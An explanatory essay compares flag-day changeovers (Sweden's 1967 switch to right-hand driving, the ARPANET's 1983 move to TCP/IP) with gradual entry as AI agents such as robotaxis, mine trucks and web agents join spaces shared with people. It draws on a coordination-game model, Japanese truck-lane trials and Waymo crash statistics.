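# Flag-Day and Gradual Transitions When AI Agents Share Environments With Humans

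## What a flag day is, and why some changes cannot be made gradually

AI agents are computer systems that choose and carry out their own actions, such as steering a taxi, placing an order on a stock exchange or filling in a form on a website. Most work in places people built for one another. Drivers on a narrow street settle who goes first with a glance or a wave, and shops design their websites for customers who can see the page and use a mouse. When an agent enters such a place, someone has to decide whether it should behave as the people there do, the people should adapt to it, or the two should have little contact.

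There are three broad ways to bring machines into an environment they share with people. The first is a clean break, in which everyone changes to new rules on one planned date or machines and people keep to separate spaces. The second is to let machines in a few at a time under the existing human rules. The third is to add a machine channel, meaning an interface or protocol made for software agents, beside the human one. Which works best depends a good deal on what happens when parties following different rules meet, and some of the clearest evidence on that comes from older changeovers that didn't involve AI.

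### Where the term comes from

A flag day is a planned date on which every participant switches at once to a new, incompatible way of doing things. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, uses the term for a software change that works with neither older nor newer versions of the systems around it, and that takes a lot of work both to make and to undo.

The entry traces the name to Multics, a 1960s operating system. Its developers changed their version of ASCII, the table that assigns a number to each character. The new table moved the braces, the vertical bar and the circumflex, so old files read with it would show the wrong symbols in those places. The developers scheduled the change for 14 June 1966, the American holiday Flag Day. Most of the files they had to alter were on CTSS, the older system on which they were building Multics. Sampson (2025), in *primary sources for the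 1966 Multics ASCII cutover*, dates the earliest known version of the entry to February or March 1977. The entry describes the change as "originally scheduled" for that June day, so the programmers may not have kept to the date.

### Sweden, 3 September 1967

Sweden, a country of 8 million people and 2 million motor vehicles, switched from driving on the left to driving on the right at five o'clock on a Sunday morning. A driving side is a convention, a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it. Neither side is much better in itself, and nobody can usefully try out the new one early.

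Sweden switched to driving on the right abruptly, but the work around the switch took four years. Baldwin described it for American highway engineers in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*. In 1955, 83 percent of voters had chosen to stay on the left. Parliament voted to switch anyway in May 1963, by almost six to one, largely because of traffic across the borders. About 1.5 million vehicles had crossed in 1955, and planners expected 15 to 20 million in 1970. Accidents involving Swedes abroad and foreigners in Sweden were rising faster than the crossings, and the planners blamed the conflicting rules. The estimated cost of the change was also rising, from 16 million kronor in 1943 to 215 million in 1959 and over 600 million (about $120 million) by 1967. Some of that rise was due to inflation, but there were also many more vehicles, signs and junctions to convert.

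To make one sudden switch possible, the authorities duplicated whatever they could. They put up new signs and covered them. They painted the new road markings in white while the old yellow ones were still in force, and told drivers to follow yellow until the day of the change and white from then on. Buses were harder because their doors opened onto the left-hand kerb. By the day of the change, at least 1,650 of the 7,700 buses had doors on both sides, so they could run on either side of the road. Most of the country then had to stop traffic for only five hours, and Stockholm for 28.

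The Swedish authorities concluded that letting drivers practise driving on the right before the changeover could do more harm than good. In simulator tests, people who drove on the left, then on the right, then on the left again made more mistakes than people who had never tried the right. A questionnaire among Swedes who had driven abroad suggested the same problem. People were still adjusting long after the changeover. The average driver lapsed into left-hand habits at least once, and about twice as many pedestrians as before looked the wrong way first. One Swedish psychologist expected the old reflex to survive in some people until 2020.

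Baldwin reported that fatal accidents over the first two months were well below the usual level for the season and that total accidents were about average. A later account in Popular Science gives 1,077 road deaths for 1967, compared with 1,313 in 1965. This is weak evidence that flag days are safe in general, because Sweden had cut its speed limits, nearly 150,000 volunteers had stood at the busy crossings, and drivers were watching for other people's mistakes. Deaths gradually rose again in later years, though they kept falling relative to the number of cars.

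Before the switch, most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, as in countries that drive on the right, so the driver sat by the kerb with a poor view for overtaking. The economist Felix Rösel, whose study Popular Science describes, estimates that an earlier change could have saved more than 4,000 lives between 1953 and 1966. If he is right, continuing to drive on the left was much more dangerous than the day of the switch.

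### The ARPANET, 1 January 1983

Documents from the time describe the ARPANET's change of protocols as slower than a flag day, though people often cite it as one. The ARPANET was the American military research network from which the internet grew. Its computers, called hosts, exchanged data using a protocol called NCP. From January 1, 1983, they had to use TCP/IP, the pair of protocols on which the internet still runs. The change looks like a textbook flag day because a host that had only NCP could not communicate directly with one that had only TCP/IP.

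In July 1980, the Defense Communications Agency's *ARPANET Newsletter* (1980) told site managers that new protocols would replace the old ones over the next three years. Vint Cerf, who led much of the work, recalls in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition* (2009) that he pressed for TCP/IP software on as many operating systems as possible for almost five years before the changeover date, and pushed for a compulsory change only once that software existed.

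NCP went out of service in January 1983, after a planned overlap with TCP of more than a year. Postel (1981), in *NCP/TCP transition plan*, accepted that the hosts could not all convert at once, so certain hosts that ran both protocols would relay remote login, file transfer and mail from November 1981 until the January cutoff.

The agency also scheduled rehearsals, announcing that the network would refuse NCP traffic for four hours on 1 October 1982, for all of 15 November, and for all of 13 and 14 December. Cerf remembers two such shutdowns, not three. One reminder to those without TCP/IP read "the end of the world is near!" At Carnegie Mellon University, a notice of 23 December preserved in the *Arpanet Protocol Thread* (1982) warned users that hosts without the new protocol would effectively be disconnected from the network.

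The agency let some hosts switch after the announced date. Two weeks into January, it published a list of 44 entries that could still use NCP, most of them until February or March and a few until 1 May. The list included MIT's Multics machine and the computer of the Network Information Center, which had been sending out the warnings. The University of Delaware forwarded mail between NCP and TCP hosts. Smallberg (1983), in *Who Talks TCP?*, tested the network on 22 February and found that 181 of the 234 hosts listed as offering remote login over TCP accepted a connection. McKenzie (2020), in *Question*, puts the end of the conversion at June 1983.

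The date was still enforced. Andrew Malis, who wrote the code that blocked NCP, recalls in the same exchange that he spent New Year's Day switching NCP off for one unapproved host after another and taking calls from unhappy site managers. The agency knew every host, could cut off any of them, and had a procedure for exceptions, which is true of few networks. When engineers were choosing a successor to the internet's addressing protocol, Partridge and Kastenholz (1994), in *Technical Criteria for Choosing IP The Next Generation (IPng)*, judged a flag day impossible because of the internet's size, complexity and distributed administration. They expected some old hosts to remain "effectively forever", and the old and new address systems still run side by side.

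### New participants and new rules

People arguing about how machines should be introduced often confuse two changes. One is the arrival of new participants, which raises the machine share, the fraction of participants that are machines. The other is a change in the convention itself. Sweden changed which side of the road people drove on, but the drivers stayed the same. A driverless taxi that keeps to the correct side and stops at red lights is a new participant following an old rule. A city can add any number of these taxis one by one without any two vehicles following conflicting rules.

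Agents can enter an environment gradually even if its rules then change abruptly. Suppose that after many years most cars in a city drive themselves, and the city decides to replace its traffic lights with a system in which cars reserve their turn by radio. The cars will have arrived gradually, but the new rule may well have to take effect on a set date. Something similar happened in Sweden, where people drove on the left but gradually bought more cars built for driving on the right. The rule suited the cars less and less, until it changed overnight.

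In practice the distinction can be unclear, because people follow many unwritten rules. A machine may obey the whole traffic code and still miss the wave that means "after you". It then introduces a new convention that nobody decided on.

### The coordination game

A small model shows when a change of convention can go gradually. Suppose participants meet in pairs, at random. If both follow the old convention, each gains *a*. If both follow the new one, each gains *b*. If they differ, each loses *d*, the mismatch cost. Let *x* be the share of participants who use the new convention. Then:

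- a user of the new convention expects *xb* − (1 − *x*)*d* from the next meeting;
- a user of the old one expects (1 − *x*)*a* − *xd*.

Setting the first above the second and rearranging, switching pays when *x* is greater than (*a* + *d*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*d*).

If *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, so that the new convention is twice as good once everyone has it, the mismatch cost moves the threshold only modestly. The threshold is 1/3 with no mismatch cost and 11/23, or about 0.48, with *d* = 10. It stays below one half however large *d* becomes.

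The mismatch penalty *d* matters far more during the transition. If participants meet at random and a fraction *x* of them have switched, a fraction 2*x*(1 − *x*) of encounters is mismatched. This is 32 percent when a fifth have switched and peaks at 50 percent when half have. At the halfway point the average payoff is 0.75 − *d*/2, which is −4.25 for *d* = 10, compared with 1 before the change begins and 2 after it is complete. The table gives the expected payoffs for *d* = 10, and its last column is for a participant who can handle both conventions at a fixed cost *c*.

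| Share using the new convention | Mismatched encounters | Old convention | New convention | Both, at cost *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% | −1.2 | −7.6 | 1.2 − *c* |
| 0.5 | 50% | −4.5 | −4.0 | 1.5 − *c* |
| 0.8 | 32% | −7.8 | −0.4 | 1.8 − *c* |

When a fifth have switched, anyone who joins them alone sees their payoff fall from −1.2 to −7.6. A voluntary change would stall at that point, and the pioneers would be tempted to switch back. An authority could force the share up gradually, but everyone would then spend longer in the worst part of the range. A flag day avoids most of this by taking *x* from 0 to 1 in one step. The case for a flag day is therefore strong for driving sides, where *d* represents a head-on collision, and weak where a mismatch causes only a moment's confusion. Even with *d* = 0, though, something has to push the share past one third.

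The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that meetings are random. Sweden and Norway kept opposite rules for decades with tolerable harm, because most drivers met only their own countrymen. Keeping the two conventions apart can replace a flag day as long as few people cross between them, and the Swedish arrangement became harder to sustain as crossings increased. The model also assigns both parties the same *d*, which is plainly false when one is a car and the other a pedestrian.

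### Translators

The last column of the table describes a translator (engineers also call it a gateway), a participant or device that can use both the old and the new convention. It recognises which one its partner uses and follows it, so it always matches, and its expected payoff is *xb* + (1 − *x*)*a* − *c*. At *x* = 0.2 and *d* = 10, that is 1.2 − *c*, which is better than staying with the old convention if *c* is below 2.4 and better than adopting the new one if *c* is below 8.8. If *c* is 0.5, for example, the translator gets 0.7, compared with −1.2 for the old convention and −7.6 for the new one. Its partners gain too, since someone on the old convention who meets a translator gets 1 instead of −10.

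Translators can also start a change when everyone else follows the old convention. If a share *t* of the population are translators, who use the new convention among themselves, each translator expects 1 + *t* − *c*, while everyone else gets 1. Translators therefore do better once *t* exceeds *c*. If *c* is 0.1, more than 10 percent of the population must be translators, whereas a change made by pure converts needed 48 percent.

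The ARPANET planners relied on this effect. Postel roughly measured the load on the relays by multiplying the number of NCP-only hosts by the number of TCP-only hosts, which is the model's *x*(1 − *x*) counted in machines. If the 200 hosts of the time had split evenly into NCP-only and TCP-only groups, the figure would have been 10,000. Postel expected most hosts to run both protocols for a while, so he projected that the load would peak at 3,825 in September 1982 and fall to zero on 31 December, with 170 hosts running both protocols and 80 running only TCP. By those numbers, switching off NCP the next morning would have cut off nobody. Postel called the numbers "rather speculative", and the 44 exemptions support that description.

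The relays also show what *c* can look like in practice. To move a file between hosts in different camps, a user had to log in to a relay, copy the file there, log out, then fetch it from the other side. Every transfer also depended on the relay, which might be down or overloaded.

The Swedish simulator tests suggest that people translate poorly between conventions that have become reflexes. Software may do better, since a program can in principle follow two sets of rules without the habits of one interfering with the other. But it still has to recognise which convention its partner is using. If it guesses wrong in a fraction *e* of meetings, its payoff in the example falls to 1.2 − 11.2*e* − *c*, so one error in ten meetings lowers the payoff by 1.12, nearly all of the 1.2. The machine's behaviour must also let the person tell what it is about to do, a quality that robotics researchers call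 legibility.

Translation also works only where interactions are separate. A web agent deals with one site at a time and can change its behavior between sites, but a car on an open road cannot keep left for one oncoming driver and right for another close behind. This is probably the most fundamental reason Sweden had to switch sides of the road all at once, on a Sunday morning, while the ARPANET could mostly convert host by host.

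### Roads, markets and the web

These quantities differ widely across three settings that AI agents now share with people. On roads, a mismatch can kill. A government writes the rules and registers the vehicles, but it has much less control over pedestrians' habits. In financial markets, trading programs and human traders send orders to the same exchanges and risk losing money. An exchange can change its rules on a chosen date and shut out members who fail to comply, much as the ARPANET's managers could. On the web, agents read pages and press buttons designed for people. A single failed encounter there usually does little harm, and nobody can set a date for every site to change.

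The three also don't have to move at the same pace. One way to think about the arrival of AI is that each field passes through its own stages. In the human period, people clearly outperform machines. In what some writers on AI strategy call the "cyborg period", people and machines working together outperform either alone. In the last stage, machines outperform people, and a human partner adds nothing or makes the results worse. Chess and go have passed through all these stages. Other fields may skip the middle stage or never reach the last.

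These stages rank ability, which does not determine who is present. The best chess programs have been stronger than any human for many years, yet people continue to play each other. City streets could likewise still be full of human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians after machines drive better than anyone. The mixed period, when people and machines both act in the same setting, can therefore last for decades after machines become better at the task.

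## The case for switching at once or keeping machines and people apart

If the mixed period is going to last for decades, it matters a lot how bad it is. Some writers on transport expect it to be worse than both the all-human roads before it and the mostly automated roads after it, and they want governments to hurry through it or avoid it. In its strongest form their argument has four premises:

1. People and machines follow different rules, even where one traffic code binds them both.
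2. Mixing them costs most when neither group is large enough to set the pattern for the other.
3. The largest gains from automation need machines to coordinate with each other, so those gains come late.
4. Governments can change the mix. They can speed it up, hold it down, or give each group its own roads or hours.

If all four are true, introducing machines gradually is about the worst policy, because it prolongs the difficult transition period and delays the gains.

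### Why the gains might come late

*Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?*, a 2016 essay on the legal commentary site Verdict, gives an example of a gain that needs coordination. Two self-driving cars on a collision course can exchange messages almost instantly and coordinate which way each will swerve. When a person is driving the other car, the self-driving car can control only its own movement, and the person reacts later and may swerve the wrong way.

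In the previous section's random-meeting model, if the machine share is *x*, both parties are machines in *x*² of encounters. That is 9 percent of encounters at a share of 30 percent, 25 percent at 50 percent and 49 percent at 70 percent. Raising the share from zero to 30 percent therefore makes 9 percent of encounters coordinated, while raising it from 70 to 100 percent adds another 51 percentage points. Anything that requires a whole group of machines, such as a junction run by radio reservations, needs an even higher machine share.

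This arithmetic leaves out the benefits a machine brings without coordinating with others. A self-driving car can't get drunk or fall asleep, so it is safer from its first day, whoever else is on the road, and the total gain grows in proportion to the share of self-driving cars. The case for switching quickly therefore depends on coordination being worth much more than these individual gains. The Verdict essay doesn't settle the question, because it considers what should happen if self-driving cars become ten, a hundred or a thousand times safer, and these ratios are hypothetical.

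Some engineers go further and think full automation is impossible in mixed traffic. One engineer, quoted in the manufacturer MHI's magazine article *Autonomous trucking shifts into gear in Japan*, says it requires moving all traffic participants into automated vehicles. That may be right for a car that can drive anywhere in any conditions, but it is too strong for a taxi service within a mapped city, since by spring 2025 Waymo's driverless taxis were giving about 250,000 paid rides a week among human drivers.

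### "The 50% Problem"

Changing Lanes' *The 50% Problem*, a newsletter essay from May 2025, develops the premise about the middle of the transition in the most detail. It opens with two human drivers and two robotaxis reaching a four-way stop together. The human drivers settle who goes first by waving or edging forward. The robotaxis detect the wave but don't interpret it, and they stay put when a driver edges forward, which holds up everyone behind them.

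According to the newsletter, this sort of problem will probably be a nuisance while machines make up less than 30 percent of traffic. Human habits still govern the road, and the machines have to adapt. Between 30 and 45 percent, there are too few human drivers for those habits to go unchallenged and too few machines to coordinate. Partly automated cars make matters worse because they hand control back to the driver in the situations that are hardest to handle. Manufacturers also program them differently, and a Tesla can be set to drive timidly or assertively with no outward sign of which setting is on.

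The newsletter puts the worst stage between 45 and 55 percent. A driver there can't tell whether the next car will brake for no visible reason, keep going, or lurch as its owner takes over. Some drivers push in front of robotaxis because robotaxis give way, and people who rely on driver assistance lose the skill they need when it fails. Still, the newsletter predicts only that driving would be worse than today, not that it would become ungovernable. Somewhere above 55 percent, and more surely at 60 or 70, machine driving becomes the norm and cars can follow one another more closely.

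These thresholds come from reasoning about imagined scenes, without traffic counts or simulations. They also depend on what counts as a machine, since the newsletter includes driver-assistance systems in the share. In the random-meeting model, mixed encounters rise gradually from 42 percent of the total at a 30 percent machine share to their peak at a 50 percent share. An abrupt change could still occur if a habit such as the "after you" wave needs a minimum number of followers to survive, but the argument doesn't establish whether that minimum lies at 20 percent machines or at 60.

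Changing Lanes offers three remedies. One is to take a limited zone from 30 to 70 percent machines quickly, within a few years. It names Singapore and Chandler, Arizona, as suitable places, but gives no machine share for either.

Outside such zones, the slow replacement of cars is an obstacle. The average American car is more than 11 years old, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank. If ages are spread evenly, cars are replaced about every 22 years, and going from 30 to 70 percent self-driving cars would take nearly nine years even if every new car drove itself. Robotaxis could speed this up, because each makes many more trips than a private car. Sweden didn't have this problem in 1967, because almost any existing car could drive on the other side of the road.

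The Swedish authorities relied on buses with doors on both sides to make their switch. The closest equivalent would be a car that can drive itself but still has a steering wheel. R Street suggests letting ordinary cars fitted with self-driving systems into machine-only zones. Once most cars could be driven either by a person or by their own systems, a city could set a date for switching.

The second remedy, capping the machine share below half with permits or fees, looks like the weakest of the three. A cap of 45 percent would keep mixed encounters near their peak indefinitely, with only a fifth of encounters between two machines. To keep the early, manageable conditions that the newsletter describes, a city would have to set the cap below 30 percent and give up most of the gains from coordination.

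The remaining option is to keep machines and people apart. A city could reserve lanes for machines at rush hour or after nine in the evening, or close whole districts to everything except automated and emergency vehicles.

Each remedy needs someone with the power to impose it. A reader commenting under the essay doubts that any government short of a dictatorship could manage the transition. Sweden is a partial counterexample, since its parliament overrode a referendum, but it asked people to drive differently, not to stop driving. A private body can impose a change more easily, as the New York Stock Exchange could when it closed its trading floor in 2020, because it owned the floor.

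Changing Lanes expects human and machine traffic to stay mixed even with its own remedies in place. Emergency crews, rural drivers and hobbyists will keep driving, and pedestrians and cyclists will remain even after the last of those drivers stops. The newsletter concludes that the future is "permanent hybridity" and that governments should design roads for it. This weakens the case for a flag day considerably. Even a complete ban on human driving would leave cars sharing city streets with pedestrians, so only roads that already exclude pedestrians could become all-machine.

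### Ending human driving

The Verdict essay argues for banning human driving once driverless cars dominate the roads, mainly because of the harm it does to others. The law lets people climb mountains because they bear most of the risk themselves, but much of the safety benefit of a self-driving car goes to people in other vehicles. Regulators also raise their standards as equipment improves, and nobody would now defend selling a car without turn signals by saying that drivers can use hand signals. The essay predicts that claiming a right to drive will one day sound as implausible as claiming a right to drive drunk.

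The essay takes seriously the losses to people who enjoy driving and to those who would be frightened in a car that drives itself, much as people who fear flying would suffer if they had no other way to travel. It weighs these losses against tens of thousands of lives saved a year. But that figure applies to a country where nearly everybody drives. By the time driverless cars dominate, they will already be saving most of those lives. If machines did nine tenths of the driving and the remaining drivers were as dangerous as in 2015, those drivers would account for very roughly 4,000 deaths a year, compared with almost 40,000 American road deaths in 2015. That is still many deaths to accept for a pastime, but it is about a tenth of the benefit the essay counts.

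According to an article on the news site CleanTechnica, a ban is unnecessary because the worst drivers will choose to stop driving. They pay the most for insurance and repairs, and many of them hate driving. Automatic braking and blind-spot warnings would make careful drivers nearly as safe as the machines. The evidence is a comparison of two drivers, one terrified and one excellent. The argument fits people who drive badly out of fear much better than those who do so because they enjoy speed, whom the article leaves to the police.

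In the law journal article *A Future without Human Driving*, Seidman and Gaon (2020) call human driving bad policy, citing 1.35 million road deaths a year worldwide and the stress and waste of commuting. Only 34 percent of American drivers say they enjoy driving "a great deal". Still, Seidman and Gaon advise against an outright ban, and against machine-only lanes for private cars, for the five to ten years their recommendations cover.

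Their reason is that the road is one of the few places where citizens of a modern democracy have to deal with each other. Rich and poor sit in the same traffic and obey the same rules. This is probably not worth many deaths, since drivers in closed cars don't get to know each other much. The objection to special lanes is stronger, because richer people will probably buy the first self-driving cars, and a reserved lane would give them a faster trip on a road that everyone paid for.

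R Street's compromise has the same problem. R Street considers a ban too politically damaging, so it proposes tolls on human-driven cars in congested districts, with automated cars exempt, followed by a gradual spread of machine-only roads. People could still drive elsewhere, as some Americans still ride horses on public roads, and those roads would be emptier. But the toll would fall on people who couldn't afford a new car.

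A ban would also be hard to reverse once people had stopped learning to drive. A city could withdraw tolls or reserved lanes more easily, because it wouldn't have to teach anyone to drive again. Seidman and Gaon want governments to hold off on a ban at least until the effects of a future without human drivers are clearer. A small incident in Japan shows the value of keeping a fallback. According to *新大阪駅ルート（阪急バス）の結果* (2026), Hankyu Bus ran a shuttle to Expo 2025 in Osaka that carried 1,764 passengers. The shuttle drove itself on one section of the route, guided by magnetic markers and a painted line, and a driver handled the rest. When the vehicle developed a fault on 6 June 2025, the company sent ordinary buses instead.

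### Mines

The longest experience of keeping machines and people apart comes from mines, where one company controls the site and decides which vehicles go where. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, in *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), advised operators to separate the autonomous fleet from manned operations "where possible", because combining them can add risks. Separation suits mines regardless of automation, and WorkSafe WA (2026), the state's safety regulator, treats it as part of road design in its general code on mine traffic.

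The manufacturers report large tonnages and no injuries. *Komatsu becomes first OEM to commission 1,000 ultra-class autonomous haul trucks*, a company announcement, says the company's autonomous trucks have moved over 11.5 billion metric tons since 2008. Komatsu also says the system has caused no injuries, according to the trade publication Skillings. Caterpillar's *Cat® MineStar™ Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem* (2024) lists 8.6 billion metric tons moved, with no reported injuries.

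Tonnes are a poor measure of risk to people, though, because they don't show how often a truck came near anyone. Most of these mines also still run autonomous trucks on the same haul roads as manned water trucks, graders and light vehicles, as Skillings notes in another article. The autonomous trucks work within electronic boundaries, with controlled intersections and remote supervision, so some of the good record may be due to tight control of a mixed site rather than to separation.

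A collision at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine, the year before the Western Australian code came in, shows what can go wrong when autonomous and manned vehicles meet. According to PACE Today, a controller had programmed an autonomous truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system but was not signposted or marked on the ground. As the truck began to turn, a manned water cart was coming the other way, and its driver could not tell from the road that a turn was possible there. Komatsu is now automating water trucks too, partly to reduce such interactions, which extends the separation between machines and people by removing another group of drivers.

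### A truck lane at night

Japan is trying to separate self-driving trucks from other traffic by lane and hour on a public road. Under the plan in MIC's *Start of Demonstrations for Self-driving Trucks on the New Tomei Expressway* (2025), the trucks were to have priority in one lane between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. on weekdays from 3 March 2025. Other drivers may still use the lane, but in METI's flyer for motorists, *自動運転車優先レーンを設定します* (2025), the organisers ask them not to obstruct the marked test vehicles. The scheme stops over New Year and other busy holidays, when sharing the road would be hardest.

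In MLIT's *自動運転車とのインフラ連携の取組について* (2026), the transport ministry found no marked change in the surrounding traffic during the trial. Heavy vehicles' use of the lane in October 2025 was within three percentage points of the previous October's figure at every hour of the night. The ministry attributes the lack of change partly to how few automated trucks there were, so the trial can't show how a busy machine lane would affect a motorway.

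On one occasion, a truck travelling at 80 km/h came up behind a vehicle doing less than 70, which stayed in front for over a minute. Most of the other problems arose at the ends of the lane. In service areas, drivers tailgated the trucks for keeping to the speed limit. Parked cars stood in the acceleration lanes, and other vehicles cut in during merges. The people on board sometimes had to take over, although the ministry found no major fault in the driving system.

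A heavy truck has difficulty merging because it accelerates slowly and its own sensors can't detect traffic far enough along the main road. The ministry installed roadside sensors that report the speed and position of approaching traffic so that the truck can time its acceleration. Without the roadside sensors, vehicles behind had to change lanes in 4 of 48 merges. With them, the truck adjusted its timing and merged smoothly in 20 of 74 attempts, and no vehicle behind had to change lanes in those 20. This comparison favours the system because the ministry selected those 20 for having gone smoothly. The next trial, on the Tohoku Expressway, will be harder because the merging lanes are about 200 metres long instead of 500.

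### A road without drivers

Another Japanese plan would separate machines from people completely, with a closed road for automated freight carriers. Officials expect such roads to cover 8 to 22 percent of a shortfall in freight capacity and to carry loads at 70 to 80 km/h, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to test autoflow roads for self driving freight vehicles*.

The first tests were much more modest. MLIT, the transport ministry, reports in *令和７年度実証実験の結果について* that the concept worked under limited conditions, mostly with single carriers moving slowly in a straight line. Merging, running several carriers at higher speeds, and maintaining a road with no people on it are left for later tests. In one test of sensors for fallen objects, the system detected 67 percent of the 12-kilogram objects and none of the 4-kilogram ones.

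The ministry also estimated that moving one truckload 10 kilometres would take 1 hour 48 minutes, including 48 minutes for automatic loading and unloading. If the carriers reached 75 km/h, the journey itself would fall from an hour to 8 minutes, and loading and unloading would take up about 86 percent of the total time. A closed road removes the human drivers along the way, but the goods still have to get on and off it, usually via an ordinary truck.

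In the United States, driverless freight is heading into ordinary traffic. *Truckers may soon share highways with 100 driverless rigs* (Knutsson, 2026) describes the prospect for human truckers. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, plans to remove the safety observer from its Dallas–Houston run by the end of 2026 (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks*, 2026). The trucks share the route, Interstate 45, with other traffic.

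## The case for gradual entry under human rules

Kodiak's trucks will join human drivers on Interstate 45 a few at a time, and most machines that work around people arrive this way. Supporters think gradual entry is both easy and good policy. Nobody can predict every way a machine will fail around people, so some failures will appear only in use, and they will do less damage if fifty cars have the fault than if fifty thousand do.

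Gradual entry also gives people time to learn how the machines behave, and regulators time to learn what to require of them. A city can withdraw a small fleet without stranding many passengers. No government has to order anyone to stop driving, which is the step that causes trouble for most flag-day plans. The benefits begin with the first machine, provided it does better than the person it replaces. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing self-driving cars when they were only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

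If machines follow the existing human convention perfectly, gradual entry avoids the harmful middle of the transition. The case for it weakens wherever they follow the convention only approximately.

### Iterative deployment

AI developers apply the same reasoning to chatbots and software agents. In what they call iterative deployment, a company releases a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulation. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company said it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap, but now saw the first such system as one point in a series of increasingly useful ones.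 If so, the best way to prepare for the next system is to learn from the current one.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to how the 2025 statement treated GPT-2, a language model the company released in stages in 2019 out of caution. Brundage had worked on that release and considered it a good example of iterative deployment. He worried that if caution looks foolish whenever the feared harm fails to appear, a company will demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it slows down.

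Yudkowsky and Soares make a more basic objection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that lessons from AI too weak to overpower people may not hold for AI strong enough to do so, and that people would get only one attempt at the stronger kind. Iterative deployment works for failures that people can notice and undo, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether AI's worst failures will be like that. Even now, a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but can't take back one that thousands of people have downloaded.

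Robotaxis don't settle that dispute, since no robotaxi fleet could overpower anyone. But they are a fairly good test of the more ordinary claims, because regulators collect crash reports and at least one company publishes its mileage.

### How Waymo expanded

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco two years later and Los Angeles in 2023, then started a limited service in Austin the following year, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In November 2025 it served five cities and gave more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County alone, according to CBS News. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that it operated in 15 cities a year later. After taking about five years to reach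 five cities, Waymo added ten more in one year.

Each expansion goes through stages, starting with closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads. California adds its own stages. An August 2026 letter from the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026) sets out separate requirements for carrying passengers free in a pilot and for charging fares. A company also needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

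Regulators have also withdrawn a deployment. Cruise, a rival of Waymo, lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, according to a paper by the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The DMV suspended them in October 2023, after a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. Losing the service hardly affected the city's traffic, as supporters of gradual entry would expect. Withdrawing a service that gives a million rides a month would be harder.

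### The crash record

The IIHS study is the best independent evidence on how these cars have done. Its main difficulty was that companies and human drivers report different kinds of incidents. Until 2025, federal rules made companies report very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the companies' descriptions of crashes between 2021 and 2024 one at a time. They removed duplicates and cases in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened. For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. An airbag deployment met that standard, but a complaint of pain from someone who then walked away did not. Only 22 percent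 of the crashes met the standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with nobody driving.

Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. With only 64 crashes, chance alone could put the true difference anywhere from about 60 to 76 percent. The judgement calls are unlikely to explain the gap either, since the researchers would have had to miss some 139 more crashes for Waymo to match the human rate. If anything, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage, because the human figure leaves out crashes that people should have reported and didn't.

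The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but the sample there was small.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles. It counts any crash in which somebody reported an injury, whoever was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police records for the same counties. It is weighted towards the districts where the taxis drive most and raised to allow for unreported injuries. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82 percent fewer. They had 95 percent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or a death. The company has not driven enough miles to report deaths separately.

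The breakdown by type of crash says more about mixed traffic than the totals do.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

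Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. Much of the remaining risk therefore probably comes from the driver behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash in Phoenix in which a Waymo braked and changed lanes because of a dog, and another vehicle hit it from behind. The Waymo may have braked more suddenly than the other driver expected.

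Even so, if robotaxis braked so strangely that people could not follow them safely, there should have been an increase, not a 40 percent reduction. The result does not support the fear that mixing robotaxis with human drivers makes roads more dangerous, at least while robotaxis are a small share of traffic.

### What these comparisons can't show about a mixed period

Waymo's 50 million driverless miles were a tiny share of the driving in the study. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places over the same years, so roughly one mile in 4,400, or 0.02 percent, was driverless. The share in central San Francisco was certainly higher, but still far below the 30 to 55 percent at which Changing Lanes predicts trouble. Waymo's good record at such a low share is therefore compatible with almost any theory of what happens when half the miles are driverless.

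The comparisons also measure what happens to the taxi, not how it affects everyone around it. In its own figures, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, because police records treat human drivers the same way. If a robotaxi stops short and two cars behind it collide with each other, Waymo's crash rate excludes that collision. It also excludes blocked junctions where nobody crashes.

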